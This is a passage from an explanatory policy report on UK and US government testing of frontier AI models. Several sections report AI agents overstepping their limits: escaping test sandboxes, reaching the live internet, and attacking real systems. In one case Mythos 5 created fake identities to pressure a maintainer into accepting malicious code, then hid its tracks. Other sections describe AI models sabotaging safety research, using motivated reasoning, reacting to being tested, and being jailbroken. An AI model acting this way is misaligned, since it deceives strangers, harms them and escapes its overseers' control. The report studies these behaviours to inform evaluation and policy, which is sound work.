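A model must succeed at all four parts to complete the process, so success on the whole process could have grown much faster than success on the parts. If a model succeeded at each part 5% of the time, and the parts were independent, it would complete all four about six times in a million attempts. At 60%, it would complete them about 13% of the time. This is a simple calculation, not a forecast. The published rates are averages over tasks, so models could average 60% and still have no chance of completing the process if they always failed at one part.

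AISI cautions against reading the scores as a sign that models could replicate under real conditions. Banks check their customers' identity, cloud companies suspend accounts that look fraudulent, and a developer might notice a very large file leaving its network. The copy would also need expensive specialised chips, and somebody would have to keep paying for them. When the report came out in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that AISI had seen early signs of autonomy only in controlled experiments.

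AISI introduced a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure the related skill of breaking out of a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run agents. Every other test in this section would be more dangerous to run on an agent that could reliably escape.

### AI that does AI research

AISI also measures how well models do simplified AI research, which testers treat as a precursor ability. Training a better model does no harm in itself, but it could bring all other dangerous abilities sooner and leave people less time to test for them.

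How much AI systems would speed up research depends on how much of the work still needs people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems do 80% of a project ten times as fast as people would, while people do the remaining 20% at their usual pace. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08, or 28%, of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. If AI systems also did the remaining 20%, it would be ten times as fast. Automating the last tasks would therefore increase the speed more than automating the first 80% did, and a benchmark made up of easily automated tasks would miss the tasks that limit the project's speed. Computing power is another limit, because an experiment that needs a month on a large cluster takes a month no matter how quickly an AI system designed it.

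AISI's letter to Burnham, quoted in The Straits Times, goes further than its published tests. AISI says that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement now look much nearer than they did a few months earlier. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes this as a tipping point, after which AI could improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or guarantee they could control. AISI also says there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. These are expert judgements about where a trend leads. AISI's access to unreleased models and the companies' staff gives its opinion some weight, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning as they could check a test result.

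Automating research would also give AI systems a chance to tamper with the work meant to keep them safe. A model that writes a developer's safety tests could make them easier to pass. AISI ran alignment tests on three versions of Claude in 2025, and in April 2026 it published an update on its methods for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

Sabotage is hard to recognise because a deliberately weakened experiment can look like a badly designed one. Testers can compare the model's safety research with its work on other, equally difficult research, and treat it as suspicious if only the safety work is worse. An outright refusal is easier to deal with because the researchers know that the work has not been done.

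### The Hugging Face attack

In December 2025 the British government said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In July 2026 several organisations discovered that agents they were testing had attacked real systems.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet during a cyber evaluation by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the testing infrastructure, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The models then combined weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and in those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to search for solutions to the benchmark.

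METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation's scoring program worked rather than steal the answers, but both explanations imply that they were trying to do well on the test.

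### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's own incident took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. OpenAI (2026) describes the task as a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what other uses were allowed or forbidden.

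In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

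In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

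Sol's actions were less serious. It used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. It also opened internet access to a server on its test machine, which held attack code meant for the range. OpenAI says the server setup did not work and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code contribution. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It paused its riskiest cyber tests by stopping all related evaluations and disabling its staff's access to the most capable models.

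AISI's investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A human reviewer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment.

The test's design contributed to the behaviour. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made the range seem impossible to solve without going out of scope. But the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

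### How AISI changed its testing

After the incident, AISI worked on tighter network controls and live monitoring. It also decided to check that every task can be solved by the intended route, and to search past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By November it had deployed monitoring during evaluations and other measures to harden its testing systems.

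The main principle behind the changes is that containment should not depend on how a model behaves. The configuration mistake in the Zero Energy range later gave the models more access than the testers had intended, but Mathur reported that the internet was off, so the models could not use that access to reach a stranger's computer. Testers will keep making configuration errors, so they need a second barrier that holds when the first fails.

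### A simulated supply-chain attack

AISI then built a test to find out whether other models would behave as Mythos 5 had. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used the test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target depends on, for example by slipping malicious code into a component that the target will later install.

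The researchers used an AI model to write 100 scenarios in which an agent has to solve a difficult hacking exercise. The instructions name the networks it may attack, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Most scenarios begin with a summary of earlier work, like the ones agents write for themselves on long tasks because they can read only a limited amount of text at once. According to the summary, every attempt so far has failed. In one scenario, the agent has already spent more than 19 hours without getting into the target.

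Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers, the websites and the people who maintain the open-source software. The testers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. They recorded how far the agent got through five stages: researching an outside party, developing an attack, creating a fake identity, trying to influence a human reviewer, and delivering malicious code.

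Astra reached the last stage in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The summaries at the start did not suggest a supply-chain attack. In a typical case, Astra stated that part of the target's software matched a real open-source project, came up with the attack on its own, and looked for the maintainer. Some runs ended while the model was still failing to create an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

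The testers picked ten of the 100 scenarios because Astra had misbehaved most often in them during early testing. Astra carried out the full attack in 26 of 50 runs (52%) of those ten. The rate across all 100 was 29.2%, so the rate in the other 90 must have been about 27%. The ten handpicked scenarios therefore raised the overall rate only slightly, although the testers had designed all 100 to draw out this behaviour.

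When Souly and colleagues added a sentence to the ten scenarios stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number of full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs (52%) to 4 in 49 (8%). Much of the behaviour therefore depended on ambiguity about what the task allowed, but an operator who had written the rule down would still be concerned by a model that broke it in 8% of runs.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action at least once in 82% of runs, while the two earlier models never asked. As in many tests of autonomous agents, the only reply was an automatic message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after stating in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. Companies also run agents with nobody available to answer questions, so a model could treat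 an automatic reply as permission there too.

### Comparing eight models

AISI later extended the test to Anthropic's models. The table shows results from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The last column lists the main reason found in each model's written reasoning in runs where it did not complete the attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
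|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
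| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more skilled version of GPT-5.5 might have gone ahead, and its successors did attack more often. Opus 4.8's measured attack rate may be too low because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

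Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, which could mean the company improved their training. But the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of the runs, so any good behavior it showed was probably not for the testers' benefit. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the newer models' better results to better alignment.

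Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. If it attacked because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt, its 32% attack rate may instead overstate what it would do on the real internet. Souly and colleagues still find the behaviour concerning. Astra often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked targets it had already called probably real. It also found false signs of simulation, claiming in one run that a string of the correct length was one character too short to be genuine. The attack also broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the environment was real.

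OpenAI's own tests rank its models the other way round. Gooding quotes OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions while browsing the web or using workplace software. Both sets of results could be right. A model might stay within limits in ordinary office work and exceed them after 19 hours of failure on a hacking puzzle. A government that relied on either test alone would misjudge which model is safer.

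### Whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real

During the July incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Its behaviour would be much less alarming if it had good reason to think they were. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recreated the moment just before the attack from the model's own summary of its work, adding evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation and, in separate copies of the same situation, asked it directly about the maintainer.

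After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking. It did so in all 25 runs with 16 edits, which puts the true rate above about 89% with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section to its summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most instructions reach a model through its operator's messages, so its own summary was a somewhat unusual place for a prohibition, but the model did have the information.

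The same gap between answers and actions appeared in five of the six other models compared. Only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real but not whether the attack would do harm, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12% it cited the date being in 2026, although that was the actual year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that was only bad at judging evidence should also have made some mistakes that favored the maintainer being real.

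Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it finish its task. They suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when the models relied on convenient false beliefs. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because AISI does not know the details of how Anthropic trained the model. It also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Motivated reasoning could make models harder to monitor, because it presents a harmful action as harmless.

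### Early evidence or badly contained tests?

All these incidents can be read as less alarming than they appear. Testers told the models to hack, removed the filters that normally stop them, and sometimes gave them tasks that looked impossible. In a separate case at the testing company Irregular, an OpenAI model that had been told it was offline attacked a real website. The name of its fictional target happened to match the site's address, and the test had been left connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found four incidents in which it had likewise told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A person told the same thing might also assume that everything they came across was part of the exercise.

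The incidents also look rare. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no cases as severe as the four it already knew about. In AISI's incident, no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems, and the activity stopped when staff shut down the machines. AISI's account is consistent with the models aiming only to finish the exercise.

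This reading fits the Irregular case well, but it doesn't explain Mythos 5's behaviour. The model kept attacking after it had evidence that its target was real, and it could identify the harm when asked. A focus on the assigned task doesn't make the behaviour harmless either. The loss-of-control scenario requires only that a system pursue something its operators did not want, and an agent that deceives strangers to finish its work meets that condition. Poor containment is part of the scenario too, because businesses that use agents will also leave connections open, write vague instructions and set impossible tasks, probably with less expertise than AISI has.

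The alarmed reading is weak on the third condition, because AISI regained control within an hour of noticing. Mythos 5 tried to cover its tracks and considered using a new identity, which shows some persistence against human opposition but is far from surviving a shutdown. To cause a catastrophe, a model would also need the replication skills that RepliBench measures, under real conditions, or access to something so important that an hour's delay in regaining control would be too long. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that current models sometimes exceed their authority in harmful ways, but weak evidence that people could not stop them.

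The two readings differ most on what would happen outside hacking exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of work. They do note that OpenAI found its model reasoning that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. The mistaken belief therefore also occurs outside tests, though it may not always lead to harm. Testers could learn more by recreating the pressures of the July incident in ordinary jobs. For example, they could give an agent a routine purchasing task, block the approved supplier, leave its questions unanswered, and see whether it waits for a person or forges an approval.

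## Testing the safeguards around a dangerous capability

AISI ran its Zero Energy and supply-chain tests with the developers' cyber filters switched off, but ordinary customers get a more restricted product. The danger also depends on how many people can access a capability and how difficult that is, so governments test the safeguards separately.

### How the layers work together

A harmful request has to get past both the model's trained refusals and the filters. The developer also watches for suspicious accounts and bans them. Some developers pay outsiders to report ways around the safeguards, or limit the most dangerous tools to vetted customers.

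Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal training and a filter each stop 90% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, only 1% of those requests get through. But attackers look for a single approach that defeats both, and if they find one, the second layer gives no extra protection against it.

Account monitoring works differently from the other safeguards because attackers risk a ban with each failed attempt to get past them. If that risk were 2%, an attacker who needed 200 attempts would have less than a 2% chance of finishing on one account. They could open another account, so the strength of this layer depends on how well new customers are checked.

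### What a safeguard test measures

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to help with something its safeguards should block. Testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, because someone planning an attack needs more than one answer. They record how much expert effort the search takes. They also need to know how fast the developer fixes the weakness, because once one person finds a jailbreak, others can copy it until it stops working.

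A successful jailbreak does not improve the model's advice. The jailbreaks AISI found drew out answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, with the same kinds of mistakes. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers and still rarely finished.

The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. It scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on the capability it unlocks, the range of attacks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak scores 0 on capability if existing tools or models already offer the same help. This helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a rival's unprotected model could lower the score without making the public any safer. Meta closed this loophole in its own framework.

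### Results from AISI and FAR.AI

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding them had become harder, however. On one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the model answer questions about biological misuse. On another, released six months later, an expert needed over seven hours and a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

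The 40-fold rise shows how much a developer can achieve with effort, but it does not show that the whole industry improved at that rate. It comes from one pair of models and from biology, one of the best-defended subjects. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on other recent systems, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. Protection was often weaker outside biology, partly because some filters cover only one subject. Hacking questions also have more innocent uses, so blocking them inconveniences more honest customers.

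More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted them. AISI thinks the developer's investment in defences matters most.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure of safeguards, because an attacker with such software can pay for computing instead of spending time.

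The nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost in dollars. It ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, all assembled from publicly documented techniques, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
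|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The two zeros are compatible with AISI's record of breaking every system, because AISI also invents new attacks for particular systems. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 of its attacks at random. If none of them worked, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would, but they can't infer anything about other kinds of attack. No attack worked on Fable 5 in this test, but a reported jailbreak led to its suspension in 2026. The choice of attacks can also make tests of monitoring software misleading, as AISI argued in a November case study.

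The gap between developers matters because an attacker refused by one model can try another. For any capability that all four models share, protection is only as strong as the safeguards on the $58 model, however much the other developers spend on theirs.

### Government tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

CAISI has published little about these companies' safeguards. In a short statement, CAISI (2025) refers readers to the companies' accounts of what it found. Those accounts are detailed, but each company chose what to disclose about its own product, and both accounts focus on problems the companies had fixed or were fixing.

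OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The flaws put customers at risk, so the quick fix doesn't show how fast OpenAI can stop people from misusing a model to make weapons.

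AISI tested that second kind of protection. Starting in May 2025, it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in several rounds, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. AISI's testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI says a member of the public who set off that many would probably lose their account.

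OpenAI helped AISI by showing it the monitors' internal reasoning, giving it details of the design and turning off account bans. An outsider without this help would probably find the same weaknesses more slowly, if at all. Testing this way is still sensible, because an attacker may have months to search and a few attackers may have help from inside the company.

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters the company uses to detect jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes found weaknesses before and after release, including universal jailbreaks. After one of these jailbreaks, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because a patch for that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones.

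Anthropic does not separate CAISI's findings from AISI's, and neither company says how long the jailbreaks took to find or fix. Outsiders therefore know that the safeguards improved, but not by how much.

The AI Security Institute says it does this work to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Developers act on the findings, so a published jailbreak was usually found in a system that has since changed.

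### Why safeguards fail once anyone can download a model

Most safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned the accounts and reported them. Anthropic was able to do this partly because it could see how people were using the model.

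Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filters or the developer's monitoring, and no company can close their account. The refusals remain at first because they are part of the model, but the UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques can remove them cheaply. If a tester later discovers a weakness, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

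Removing certain dangerous material from the training data is one safeguard that might still work after people download the model, because the model may never learn the harmful skill. AISI described early evidence for this in 2025, but it was not yet clear how precisely the method could remove a dangerous ability while leaving useful ones intact. The method also seems harder to apply to hacking, where the dangerous skill overlaps with ordinary programming.

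### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. AISI estimated that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

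The lower figure comes from short cyber tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. V4-Pro's lag there was longer than the headline range, because Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier when it came out.

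Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both models were also cheaper to use than comparable closed models. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could use the savings to make many more attempts, which may partly compensate for a weaker model.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), a later estimate from the research group Epoch AI, puts the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The evidence supports a lag of roughly half a year better than it supports a steadily closing gap.

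The testing company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives in two simulated company networks and DeepSeek 73%. In the harder network, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek 21. These scores can't be converted into a lag in months, but they show that much of the same ability is available to everyone even when access to the best model is restricted.

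GPT-6 Astra, which later defeated Zero Energy, came out in September 2026. If open-weight models remain 4 to 10 months behind closed ones, one of similar skill would appear between January and July 2027, consistent with the NCSC's forecast of 2027. AISI's estimate of the lag covers only cyber skills, and AISI cautions that it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden jump that closed ones made in April 2026. Still, a government that finds a dangerous cyber capability behind safeguards today should plan for it to be available without them within a year.

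### The assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes had a chance to test this expectation when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their first findings on 23 July. According to a commentary in Just Security, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from AISI. The commentary's author complains that Western testers had long concentrated on American systems.

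The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models and ahead of GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full runs of The Last Ones completed | – | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Overall score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | – |
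| ExploitBench tasks ending in the most severe kind of exploit | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The size of the lag depends on the measure. An open-weight model completed The Last Ones three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model of any kind to do so. But it succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Kimi K3 produced no exploits of the most severe kind, which suggests a larger gap in that skill. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests, so they called their findings preliminary.

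Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. The American models also attacked freely, but only because their safeguards were disabled for the tests. A criminal who can't get past those safeguards can use only the restricted versions of the American models, so Kimi K3 may be more useful to them even though it is weaker. Comparing capabilities alone can therefore make an open-weight release look safer than it is.

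### Can strong safeguards justify a release?

OpenAI has justified releasing models in two ways, depending on who would hold the weights. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did less well than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its High level for biological risk. OpenAI based the decision to release gpt-oss on capability because anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the model's refusals. In contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) treats a closed model as High in both cyber and biology, and the company released it with safeguards.

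One argument for releasing such models behind safeguards is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 13 large American firms before offering it more widely. Research quoted by Mediafax found that these firms disclosed about 120% more software flaws relative to Chinese firms without access, and about 40% more relative to large non-Chinese firms. The second figure is probably the better guide because the firms were more alike, though Anthropic had chosen the 13 itself. Even so, a gain of that size during a half-year lead would let defenders repair many flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

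The opposite view is that capability alone should decide, because safeguards can fail after release. By late 2025, AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, and someone who stole a model's weights would not need a jailbreak. A company might also relax its filters later under pressure from competitors. A model that lacks a dangerous skill stays safe without anyone having to maintain safeguards.

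How much harm one success could do seems to me the wrong thing to leave out of either rule.

Suppose safeguards stop 99 of every 100 people who would misuse a model. If all 100 would have carried out ransomware attacks, the safeguards prevent nearly all the damage, but if any one of them could start a pandemic, the person who gets through is still an unacceptable risk. Strong safeguards are a good reason to release a closed model when misuse would cause limited, repairable harm, but a poor one when a single failure could be catastrophic. In both cases, the decision to release open weights has to depend on what the model can do.

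Safeguards can also block legitimate work, and a rule based on them has to account for that. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, closed models misclassified the company's work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, because a filter that blocks everything would pass a test of refusals alone.

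In a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made the related argument that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is persuasive for skills that attackers already have but weaker for a new capability, because attackers can use a published model the day it appears, while a hospital or water company may need months to repair the flaws it finds.

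## What governments do with the results

Government testers usually report a problem to the developer privately. The developer then decides whether to fix it, restrict access to the model, postpone the launch or go ahead as planned. No British or American testing body can overrule that decision, but governments can intervene in other ways. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its release, over a weakness that researchers at another company had found.

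### From a private report to a release

Weak safeguards are the easiest problem to fix. OpenAI, for example, took at most one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. A dangerous capability is harder to remove, so the developer may have to add safeguards, limit the model to approved customers or delay the release, all of which cost money.

Test results can also help people who have no say over a model's release. For example, the NCSC used AISI's Zero Energy results to press British organisations to strengthen their defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The public saw those results too late to argue about the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

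The power to stop a release differs between the UK, the US and the EU.

| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally decides on a release? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Can the government demand access to a model? | No | Not under its testing programmes | Yes, on grounds set out in the AI Act |
| Can it stop or withdraw a model? | AISI cannot, and no other body has a power designed for this | Not under its testing programmes, but it has used export controls | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
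| What happens if a developer refuses a test? | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | A possible fine |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the main American order on testing on 2 June 2026. Most of its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns defending computer networks. Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

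The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

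The 30 days therefore end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that offered three would still be within the framework. A full 30 days is enough for most cyber tests. It is far too short for a laboratory trial with volunteers, but the order's benchmark doesn't cover biology or chemistry.

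The Congressional Research Service says a dangerous model could escape review if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. The order also relies on existing budgets. If many companies take part, federal computers will hold sensitive details about several unreleased models, which would make those computers an attractive target for spies.

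Section 3 ends with a clause that rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The clause doesn't change officials' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### One agency as standard-setter and judge

The order gives the decision on covered frontier models to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials. The wording is slightly ambiguous. It directly follows an instruction to "determine the threshold", so it could mean that the director only sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it more broadly, to mean that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The federation, a science policy think tank, objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the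 authority to catch the NSA's mistakes.

The agency may also want to use the models it assesses. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum in which he told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that hopes to use a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

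However, the NSA knows what hostile states can do, and a single decision-maker can act fast. Wrongly designating a model also does limited harm under the order, because its developer faces only a request for access, which it can refuse. Wrongly leaving a model off the list matters more, because the government may not examine it further, and hospitals and power companies may lose the chance to prepare for it.

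The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These are independent organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The Department of Defense would designate some of them as assessors, and agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. They take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, so they have no stake in the outcome.

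This would probably catch technical errors, such as a benchmark task that no model could solve. It would protect less against political pressure, because the centres depend on contracts from the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. The extra step would also use up some of the 30 days. The federation considers the lost time manageable, which seems right if the assessors check the benchmark in advance instead of repeating the whole test for every model.

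The federation's other proposal is that NIST publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. The order contains no such criteria, although early access to a powerful model could be worth a great deal to a bank or a software company. Keeping the criteria secret would be hard to defend, since a list of qualifications would reveal nothing about how to attack a network.

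### A confidential framework

The agencies met their deadline. In early August a White House official said the framework was complete and talks on the next steps had begun, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House did not publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether they took part.

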